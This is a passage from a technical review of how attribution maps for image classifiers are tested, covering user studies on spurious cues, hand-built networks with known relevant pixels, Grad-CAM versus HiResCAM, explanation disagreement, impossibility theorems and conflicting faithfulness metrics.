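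Two experiments tested how people interpret the maps. In the 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it. When the classifier relied on backgrounds, the median ratings were 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Participants rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

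The 2022 experiment had 200 participants and added a comparison group that saw only predictions. The researchers also told half of the participants that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tried TCAV, which scores named concepts, and a method that shows the most influential training images. The table gives the median recommendations.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
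|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. SmoothGrad maps lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 would not stop a hospital from buying the classifier. TCAV doesn't solve the problem of unknown cues, because someone has to name a concept, such as "tag", before TCAV can score it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations expose unknown cues, and gives a more optimistic assessment of some of them.

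An engineer who suspects the cross can test it more directly than with any map. Zhou and colleagues point out that anyone who knows about an artifact can compare the model's predictions on the same images with and without it. The engineer can add the cross to X-rays that the classifier called healthy and count how many it now classifies as pneumonia.

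## Networks whose relevant pixels are known by design

Because of the Rashomon effect, even carefully designed training images don't determine which cues a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, for example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network was right every time when given only the objects near the edge, but no better than chance when given only the central ones.

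They therefore designed the network as well as the data and set its weights by hand, so that the ground truth came from the model itself. Other researchers also take the ground truth from the model, but they start with a trained network and cut some of its connections so that part of the image can't affect the output.

### A network that counts colours

The main network in AttributionLab identifies the colour that covers the most pixels. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). The network detects the patch colours, counts the pixels of each, and uses each count as that colour's logit.

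The detector consists of ReLUs that check whether a whole number $x$ equals a chosen number $N$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

The first function is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $N = 5$, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. To detect the colour $(R, G, B)$, the network combines three of these checks:

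$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

This is 1 only when all three values match.

Two properties of the network determine the ground truth. Adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output (sensitivity), and every such pixel changes it equally (symmetry). Zhang and colleagues assign 1 to each pixel of the winning colour and 0 to each background pixel. Pixels of the other colours get −1 because, through the softmax, they lower the output for the winning colour.

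The key correctly marks which pixels matter, but its equal scores don't exactly fit either output. The other colours don't affect the winner's logit, so their pixels should get 0 for that output. They do affect the winner's probability, but very unequally. If three colours have 120, 100 and 60 pixels, removing a pixel of the second colour changes the probability vastly more than removing one of the third. Even removing a pixel of the winning colour lowers it by less than four billionths.

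They also wanted the network to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, as trained networks can. So they added channels that switch on for any colour other than the background and patch colours, and connected these channels to the counter at random.

### Which methods pass

To score a map $a$ against the key $g$, they compute

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i |a_i g_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i |a_i g_i|}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

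and combine the two in an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. If the key for four pixels is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the map gives them 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. A method fails if its F1 is below 0.5.

A map of ones has perfect recall, so it would pass if the relevant pixels covered at least a third of the image, but they probably cover far less. In a simpler version of the test, with white patches on black, the best possible deletion score implies that about 5% of the pixels are white, which would give a map of ones an F1 of about 0.09.

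Integrated Gradients and occlusion both passed when the baseline was the true background, but failed when it was black. The two baselines look almost the same to a person, but black is an unfamiliar colour to this network, so an all-black image activates the random connections at every pixel. Changing the background from black to dark grey therefore changes the output, and Integrated Gradients attributes that change to the background. Its map may correctly explain why the output differs from the output for a black image, but it does not show which pixels the network counts. In the version with white patches, where black is the true background, Integrated Gradients was close to perfect on nearly every image.

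Other methods also had mixed results:

- DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the coloured pixels but often got their signs wrong. It passed only when the signs were ignored.
- LIME's result depended on the program that divided the image into patches. It failed with one older program, but with a recent one, the Segment Anything Model, it passed even at a threshold of 0.6.
- Grad-CAM passed when judged only on pixels of the winning colour, against a blurred version of the key that allowed for its coarse maps.

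### Testing removal metrics against a known answer

A network whose relevant pixels are known can also test the metrics. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by F1 and checked whether deletion, insertion and **Sensitivity-N** gave similar rankings. Sensitivity-N replaces $N$ random pixels at a time and measures the correlation between the change in output and the total attribution of those pixels. The table gives each metric's reported rank correlation with F1.

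| Metric | Unseen inputs disturb the network | Unseen inputs do not disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

They conclude that removal metrics are unreliable when unfamiliar inputs produce erratic outputs. All three metrics replaced pixels with black, which is unfamiliar to this network.

The table's two columns are hard to compare because the first uses F1 scores for pixels of the winning colour and the second uses F1 scores for all coloured pixels. According to the rankings in the appendix, deletion put the eight methods in the same order for both networks, so its apparent improvement comes entirely from the change in ground truth. Those rankings also don't reproduce the correlations in the table. When all coloured pixels are the ground truth throughout, they give correlations of 0.50 and 0.76 for insertion, 0.67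 for both networks for deletion, and 0.40 and 0.43 for Sensitivity-N. The appendix also describes the second network as still susceptible to unseen inputs.

The evidence for a disturbance is therefore strongest for insertion, which starts from an entirely black canvas. In the version with white patches, the correlations were 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00, but Zhang and colleagues had adapted the metrics for that version to effectively count white pixels, which almost guaranteed close agreement with the key.

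### A network cut off from the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested a network much closer to ordinary ones. They removed the last pooling step from a VGG-16 design, so the final activation maps had 14 rows. They fixed at zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows to the classifier, and trained the remaining weights on ImageNet. The network classified 66.5% of validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design with no weights fixed at zero.

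The top five rows of the grid still respond to pixels well below them, because each cell in a late layer covers a wide region of the image. Tracing these regions back through the layers shows that only the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24%, can't affect the output. Any attribution to those rows is wrong, whatever the network has learned.

They made 100 test images by joining the top of one animal photograph to the bottom of another of the same class. For another 100, they used an image generator to show two animals of the same kind, one on top of the other. A second animal therefore appeared in the region that the network ignores. The score is

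$$\mu = 100 \times \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in \text{unseen}} a_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

and should be zero. Ablation-CAM, one of the methods in the table, weights each channel by how far the class score falls when that channel is switched off.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
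| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The formula takes square roots, so these numbers are not percentages of the total attribution, and a constant map would score about 49. Grad-CAM's 22.7 corresponds to about 7% of the sum of squared scores, compared with 24% for a constant map. Grad-CAM therefore highlights the unseen region less than chance would, but still enough to mislead someone looking at the second animal. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class, did slightly worse than a constant map.

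Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a small untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer, cut off from the lower half of its activation maps. If the network has $V$ filters, the expected Grad-CAM score of a cell is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\|m\|$$

where $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the activation maps before and after pooling, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and $\|m\|$ is the size of the pixel values beneath the cell. With more than 20 filters, the expected score is positive wherever the image isn't black, even in the half that has no effect.

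This result depends partly on Grad-CAM's final ReLU. With random weights, a cell's total is as likely to be negative as positive, so setting the negative totals to zero makes the average positive. The experiment is better evidence about trained networks than about networks with random weights.

### Why Grad-CAM highlights cells that the network ignores

Suppose the last convolutional layer has one channel and two cells, with activations 1 and 3. The classifier multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0, so the logit is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2, and all of it comes from the first cell.

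The gradient of the logit is 2 in the first cell and 0 in the second. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to get a channel weight of 1 and multiplies both activations by it, so its map is (1, 3). The second cell gets the higher score even though it has no effect on the logit.

**HiResCAM**, which Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, introduced to fix this, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

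$$L^c(u,v) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k(u,v)}\, A^k(u,v)$$

Here the map is (2, 0). In the earlier 2 by 2 example, Grad-CAM gave the top right cell a zero although the cell's active channel had a positive gradient there. HiResCAM gives that cell 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact for any network that ends in one fully connected layer, if applied to the last convolutional layer. The logit in such a network is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, so the gradient of the logit with respect to each activation is that activation's weight. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient, which gives the same weighted activations that the network adds up.

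Now suppose the network pools the two cells before the linear layer, which has a weight of 2. The logit is

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 3}{2} = 4$$

The gradient is 1 in both cells, so averaging it changes nothing, and both methods give (1, 3). This time the result is correct, because the second cell contributes three times as much as the first. In general, a linear layer with weight $w_k$ after pooling over $Z$ cells gives every cell of channel $k$ the same gradient, $w_k/Z$. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the original CAM then produce maps that are identical up to scale.

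ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets normally end this way, so a test that uses only the last convolutional layer of these networks can't expose the fault. This may explain why *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found the two methods' maps nearly identical and kept only Grad-CAM. If a classifier ends in global average pooling, such agreement follows from the formulas and isn't evidence that either map is right.

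To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin removed the pooling at the end of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121. On VOC photographs, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for every class. HiResCAM's error was zero, but only because they calculated the true contributions with HiResCAM's own formula, which the proof justifies for these networks.

Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless matched the marked objects better, with an average IoU of 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the ResNet. Draelos and Carin also showed people 250 pairs of maps, and the viewers usually judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For "sofa", 80% of the answers chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused and 13% chose HiResCAM's. Judging the methods by localisation would therefore have favoured the one whose maps were wrong about the network.

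HiResCAM's guarantee also has limits. It applies only to the cells of its map, and stretching the map over the image can assign their scores to the wrong pixels. On the masked VGG, HiResCAM always left the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only the lowest 24% has no effect on the output. The guarantee also does not hold when several layers follow the last convolution. HiResCAM then has the same problem with saturation as gradient times input, and can score an activation as zero even though the output depends on it.

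### Mosaics with disconnected tiles

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used disconnection to improve the grid pointing game, which tests whether an attribution method highlights the right photograph in a mosaic. In one ordinary mosaic with two species of dog, occlusion highlights both dogs when applied to the logit for one species. This counts as a mistake in the game, even though features of the other dog do affect that logit.

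In their version, **DiFull**, the tiles pass through the convolutional layers separately and each has its own classifier, so only the top left tile can affect the top left classifier's output. They put another photograph of the same class in the bottom right to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

They tested VGG11 and ResNet18, using photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence:

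- Gradient methods were almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero.
- Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected tile changes nothing.
- Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the class. It averages the top left tile's gradients with the zeros from the other tiles and applies the result everywhere. If the two copies produced equal activations and the other tiles none, its score would be 0.5.
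- LayerCAM, which doesn't average gradients, avoided this mistake.
- RISE did poorly, because a disconnected tile shares masks with the one that matters.

RISE's result is partly the fault of the scoring, which counts the positive scores that RISE gives even to irrelevant pixels as misplaced attribution.

A less strict version, DiPart, keeps a separate classifier for each tile but lets the convolutional filters extend across tile borders. The results were very similar. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), the extended version of the paper, describes DiPart as the more natural setting.

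Rao and colleagues also note that comparisons are often unfair because Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, while gradient methods explain all of it. When they applied Integrated Gradients to the final convolutional layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM on the ordinary mosaics. Heavily smoothing its pixel maps also eliminated the difference on VGG11. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage on mosaics may therefore come from the layer where it is applied and the smoothness of its maps.

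DiFull can only identify attributions that are certainly wrong. Like the ordinary game, it can't test how a map divides its score within the right tile.

### Grad-CAM's mixed record

These results help explain why Grad-CAM does well on some tests and badly on others. Averaging the gradients does no harm if the network treats all positions alike. It does the most harm if the network treats them differently and something irrelevant activates the same channels as the relevant object.

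| Test | How the network uses positions | Grad-CAM's result |
|---|---|---|
| BAM, with ResNet-50 | Pools all cells equally | Among the best |
| AttributionLab | Counts pixels equally everywhere | Passes on pixels of the winning colour |
| CLEVR-XAI | Uses the object that the question is about | Lowest score |
| Masked VGG | Ignores nine of 14 rows | Highlights the unseen animal |
| DiFull | Uses one tile per classifier | Highlights both copies of the class |

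The masked VGG and DiFull images contain a second example of the same class, which causes the same difficulty for Grad-CAM as similar objects in CLEVR-XAI. Grad-CAM does well on BAM because ResNet-50's pooling layer makes its gradient averaging harmless, so those results don't apply to these cases.

This doesn't explain why Grad-CAM did better on the FunnyBirds images with VGG-16, which doesn't pool in this way, than with ResNet-50, which does. ResNet-50's coarser grid may have hurt Grad-CAM more than averaging the gradients did on VGG-16. If the DenseNet121 in the chest X-ray study had its usual final layers, averaging wasn't the reason Grad-CAM outlined disease poorly, and the coarse grid or the classifier itself is a likelier cause.

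### Unit tests and the division of credit

Programmers use unit tests to check one small behaviour at a time. *XAI-Units* applies this idea to attribution methods. Lee and colleagues built small networks that take tables of numbers as input. Each network has one behaviour, such as a weighted sum, a logical "or", or an input whose weight depends on another input.

All the methods were nearly perfect on the weighted-sum network, but they differed on the other networks. On the "or" network, gradient times input had a mean squared error of 3.287, while Integrated Gradients had no error.

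The tests also exposed a bug in Captum, a widely used software library. Its implementation of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a network in which some inputs can't affect the prediction. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step to the softmax output instead of the logits. When they applied it to the logits, the error fell to zero. On a trained network, a user could easily have mistaken the wrong scores for a quirk of the model.

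Even when every weight is known, researchers need a rule for dividing credit among the inputs. Suppose one input adds 3 to the output and a second, which has no effect alone, cancels that 3. Lee and colleagues' answer key adds the inputs in a fixed order, which gives them 3 and −3. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives them 1.5 and −1.5, so it scores lower against this key even though it describes the same network.

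The key can also conflict with the purpose of the test. One network's output depends on an input being zero, as a prediction might depend on a heart rate of zero. Lee and colleagues say a good method should give that input a nonzero score, but their key measures the effect of setting an input to zero, so an input that is already zero scores zero.

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, faced the same problem with images. They built a convolutional network by hand from logical operations on small patterns, arguing that adjusting weights is easier than designing training data that rules out every shortcut. When two patterns are required, each gets full credit, but when either is enough, the patterns present share the credit. They left out some classes because the right answer was ambiguous. Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad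 had a precision of 0.70 on pixels that supported the class, but only 0.44 and 0.47 on pixels that counted against it.

XAI-Units tests images with trained networks rather than hand-built ones, and it assumes that a good map highlights the foreground shape. About 95% of the attribution fell on the shape with a convolutional network and about 70% with a transformer, but the transformer may have used more of the background.

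### Does failure on an artificial network count?

Nobody uses networks like these, so an attribution method's results on them may not carry over to trained classifiers. AttributionLab's orange detector, for example, responds to (255, 127, 0) but not to (254, 127, 0), a difference no person would notice. SmoothGrad's noise would move almost every pixel off its exact colour, so failing on this detector would be weak evidence of how SmoothGrad works on a trained classifier.

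In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, and the results provide evidence for this objection. On the "or" task, the error of gradient times input was 3.287 on the hand-built network but only 0.066 on the trained ones, although the two kinds of network computed almost the same outputs. Gradient methods also did better on trained networks when one input cancelled another. On several other tasks, methods did worse on the trained networks, perhaps because the ground truth didn't exactly fit those networks. A method's error on a hand-built network is therefore a poor predictor of its error on other networks.

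Zhang and colleagues reply that most attribution methods are supposed to work for any network of a given kind, so a method that is unfaithful for even one such network refutes that general claim. They accept that passing the test proves much less. Lee and colleagues add that only building a network by hand guarantees that it follows the intended rule.

This reply is sound, but it doesn't tell a user whether the failure will happen on a particular classifier, which depends on the cause of the failure. DiFull shows that Grad-CAM can fail on a ResNet18 with separate classifiers for each tile, but an ordinary ResNet18 pools all its cells equally, so this failure can't occur at its last layer. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline because black made the network behave erratically. This could also happen with a trained network, but it is harder to detect there.

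The masked VGG is the hardest case to dismiss because its learned weights came from ordinary ImageNet training, it is only five percentage points less accurate than the unmasked version, and the cause of the failure is known. Any network that gives different positions different weights can have the same problem, even if none of the weights is zero.

An engineer with a pneumonia classifier can therefore start by checking which layers follow the last convolution. If the network pools the last activation maps and applies one linear layer, Grad-CAM divides the logit correctly among the maps' cells, although these may be too coarse to separate the printed cross from the shoulder beside it. If the network has one fully connected layer without pooling, HiResCAM gives the correct division. If several layers follow the last convolution, neither method is guaranteed to be correct. The engineer could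 then modify a copy of the network so that it receives no input from one corner of the image, retrain it, and check whether the maps still highlight a cross printed there.

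## Why methods and metrics disagree

Suppose the hospital's engineer makes two maps of the same X-ray, one highlighting the printed cross and the other the lung. Knowing every weight in the classifier might not settle which map is right, because the engineer would still need a rule for dividing credit for the output among the pixels, as with the hand-built networks. Attribution methods use different rules, and so do the metrics the engineer might use to choose between the maps.

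### How much the maps differ

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as a disagreement between explanations. All but one said that raw scores from different methods aren't comparable. The data scientists looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs, and the researchers turned these answers into six measures.

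The table applies the measures to two invented maps of a gazelle photograph. The first gives the head 5, the legs 3, the grass −2 and the sky 1. The second gives the head 6, the grass 4, the legs 2 and the sky 1. Features are ranked by absolute value, largest first, and the first four measures use only the top three.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both maps have | 1.00 |
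| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that also have the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orders, here for all four features | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 0.83 |

Feature agreement can be high by chance. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, where two random sets of five would share 71% of their features on average.

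Krishna and colleagues explained a ResNet-18's predictions on 1,449 VOC photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples masks, scored regions taken from the dataset's annotations. The two methods had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on the size of the features, but they changed the methods along with the feature size, so either change could explain the difference.

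Rank correlation can also be low when two maps highlight the same pixels. If they highlight exactly the same 5% of the pixels and order the rest at random, their rank correlation is only about 0.14. Still, a correlation of 0.001 is what two unrelated orderings would give.

Some of the disagreement arises because gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline, while the gradient and SmoothGrad don't. On tabular data, the methods within each pair agreed well, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, even for logistic regression, whose weights can be read directly.

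Of the 25 interviewees, 21 (84%) said they often ran into disagreements. Krishna and colleagues then ran an online survey, also with 25 participants, about a network that predicts whether a defendant is at high risk of reoffending. Each prompt showed two methods' scores for the same prediction. According to the appendix, the researchers had chosen the case on which the two methods' rankings agreed most, yet 68% of the responses were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree".

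Participants who preferred one method most often cited its theory or publication date (33%) or said that its scores matched their intuition (32%). Matching intuition only shows that a map is plausible, and intuition would favour a map that highlights the lung over one that highlights the cross, even if the classifier used the cross. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five (36%) had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed using a metric. The paper's figure of 86% combines the first two groups, a total of 12 people.

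### Four answers for a function that everyone knows

Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

For nonnegative inputs, this function is their sum, capped at 1. It could describe a classifier that adds up the ink in two printed crosses, up to a limit. The output is 1 at the input (1, 0.5) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
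| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the output change if this input changes very slightly? |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 | How much does the output fall if this input becomes 0? |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | How much does this input add as both grow from 0 in proportion? |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 | How much does adding this input raise the output, averaged over both orders? |

The inputs add up to 1.5, which exceeds the cap of 1, so a slight change to either has no effect and the gradient is zero. Removing $x_1$ leaves an output of 0.5, while removing $x_2$ leaves it at 1. On the straight path from the baseline, the sum reaches 1 two thirds of the way along, so the average gradient is 2/3 for both inputs. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the input values, 1 and 0.5. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If $x_1$ is added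 first, it gets the whole increase of 1. If $x_2$ is added first, each input gets 0.5.

RISE would give a fifth answer. If its masks switched each input on or off independently, it would score each input by the average output over the masks that keep it, giving 1 and 0.75.

All of these scores are computed correctly, and the function is fully known. A map can be true only relative to a question, but once someone chooses the question, some answers are clearly wrong. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.33 for $x_2$ is a poor prediction of the effect of erasing the second cross, which leaves the output unchanged. Occlusion's scores don't divide the full increase of 1 between the crosses, since they add up to only 0.5.

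### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often use a map to predict how the output would respond to a change in the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that these predictions can fail entirely when the method is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

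They imagine a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two ways the model might behave near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it". Specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For any rule the user might adopt,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

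A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of interest. Second, the model family must be able to represent either behaviour near the input and simple piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

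One input is enough to see why it holds. Take the baseline 0, the input 1 and the functions

$$x, \qquad \min(1, 2x), \qquad \min(3x, 2 - x)$$

All three functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness forces each to have a score of 1. Near the input, however, the first function rises, the second is flat and the third falls. Conversely, the function $|2x - 1|$ has the same output at 0 and at 1, so its score is zero even though its slope at the input is 2. A score of zero on the printed cross therefore doesn't prove that changing the cross would leave the prediction unchanged.

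These guarantees concern the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way a feature should change, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image test changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, so it provides little evidence about whether a map can find an important object.

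The scores can still be a correct division of the change from the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or occlusion, which aren't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds when the change is small enough. The theorem also doesn't show that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey interpret it that way. Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree perfectly on the three functions above, even though neither reveals the slope.

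According to Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Han and colleagues (2022) treat LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods as different kinds of local function approximation. Each method in effect fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier around the input. The methods differ in which inputs they try to match and how they measure the error. Elangovan and Ting cite Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single method can approximate a model well everywhere.

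For the capped sum, the constant 1 is an exact fit near (1, 0.5), which is why the gradient there is zero. Near the baseline, $x_1 + x_2$ is an exact fit, but at (1, 0.5) it predicts 1.5 rather than 1. The best linear model for all four combinations of present and absent inputs misses each of them by 0.125.

The difficulty arises only when the classifier is more complicated than the models that the methods fit. The account also doesn't establish which inputs a user should care about, and a good fit to those inputs may be all that the user needs. For example, someone interested in tiny changes to an image doesn't need the gradient to describe a blank image well. The account leaves out Guided Backpropagation and class activation maps, so it doesn't explain their disagreements.

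### Metrics pick the method that shares their question

A user who turns to a metric to settle the matter meets the same difficulty. **Infidelity**, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Yeh and colleagues, measures how well a map's scores predict the effect of disturbing the input. If the disturbance removes a random set $S$ of inputs, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i - \big(f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

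and lower is better. The table gives the scores that minimise it for the capped sum.

| What the metric does to the input | Best scores | Method that gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Changes each input very slightly | (0, 0) | Gradient |
| Removes one input at a time | (0.5, 0) | Occlusion |
| Removes one, the other or both, equally often | (0.67, 0.17) | None of the four |
| The same, but with overwhelming weight on removing both | (0.75, 0.25) | Shapley value |

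Every row uses the same formula, and only the choice of disturbance changes which method scores best. Deletion would not distinguish occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, because all three rank $x_1$ first.

Metrics often conflict on trained networks. For example, randomisation and occlusion tests place Guided Backpropagation at opposite ends of their rankings. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, that the best method on one was often the worst on another, and that some metrics depended strongly on settings whose influence was undocumented. Elangovan and Ting report that LATEC, a larger benchmark from 2024, covered 17 methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations, and that conflicts between metrics made the rankings unreliable. Since 17 methods and 20 metrics make only 340 pairs, the benchmark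 must also have varied other things, such as the networks and data.

Metrics can agree weakly because of noise or because they measure different things, and more test images would help only with noise. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) used eight metrics to evaluate maps that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction, on handwritten digits and wine data. Most metrics ranked the methods consistently from one sample to the next but agreed little with each other, so noise is unlikely to be the main cause. Some disagreement was to be expected, since the metrics cover properties as different as how concentrated a map is and whether it responds to added uncertainty.

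Elangovan and Ting used two metrics to measure how stable LayerCAM maps were during training, and the metrics ranked three networks in opposite orders. InceptionV3 was the most stable when measured by the overlap of highlighted areas, followed by DenseNet201 and ResNet50V2. The correlation between the same maps was lowest for InceptionV3 (0.22), followed by DenseNet201 (0.37) and ResNet50V2 (0.40). Large highlighted areas can overlap well even if the pattern inside them has changed.

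A method can also score poorly because of the network's behaviour. A common robustness test adds slight noise to an image and lowers the method's score if the map changes. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that noise of at most 0.05 on one image caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies. A faithful map should change when the prediction does, so they propose comparing maps only for images to which the network gives a similar logit.

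MetaQuantus evaluates metrics by how they respond to small and large disturbances. Hedström and colleagues used it to score the reliability of their randomisation tests. It can expose a noisy or unresponsive metric, but it can't show that a metric measures faithfulness, since a test may favour blurry maps very reliably. Comparing a metric with a known answer, where one is available, is a stronger check. In AttributionLab, insertion's correlation with the known answer was as low as 0.02 in one case.

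### Nine metrics and fifteen methods

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested 15 methods on three datasets and two networks. They used five faithfulness metrics, three metrics that compare maps with marked objects, and one that measures how similar the maps for two classes are. Their own method, Expected Gaussian IG, averages Integrated Gradients over 16 random-noise baselines.

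The table gives averages for some of the methods and metrics. Monotonicity correlation measures whether groups of pixels with higher scores have larger effects on the output. Rank accuracy is the CLEVR-XAI measure, applied here to marked objects. Guided IG, unlike Integrated Gradients, chooses its path by changing pixels with low gradients first.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Monotonicity correlation | Rank accuracy | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
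|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gaussian IG | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.358 | 0.651 | 0.400 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.375 | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.302 | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.203 | 0.606 | 0.612 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.252 | 0.634 | 0.562 |

Among the methods that ran on both networks, Expected Gaussian IG came first on seven of the nine metrics. Gradient times input came first on monotonicity correlation, and Guided IG on rank accuracy. The metrics disagree more about the rankings below first place. Across the 13 entries with results for both networks, the rank correlation between deletion and insertion works out at 0.78, but between deletion and monotonicity correlation it is only 0.08, even though those two are both supposed to measure faithfulness.

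Winning on most metrics is better evidence than winning on one, provided the metrics don't share a bias. The five faithfulness metrics here all replace pixels with the average colour of the training images, and the noise baselines are centred on mid-grey, which is probably close to that average. This may give Expected Gaussian IG an advantage over methods with a black baseline. Similarly, blurred baselines did well when Nieradzik and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image. Such an advantage can't explain Expected Gaussian IG's lead on class similarity or on two of the object metrics, because these don't remove any pixels.

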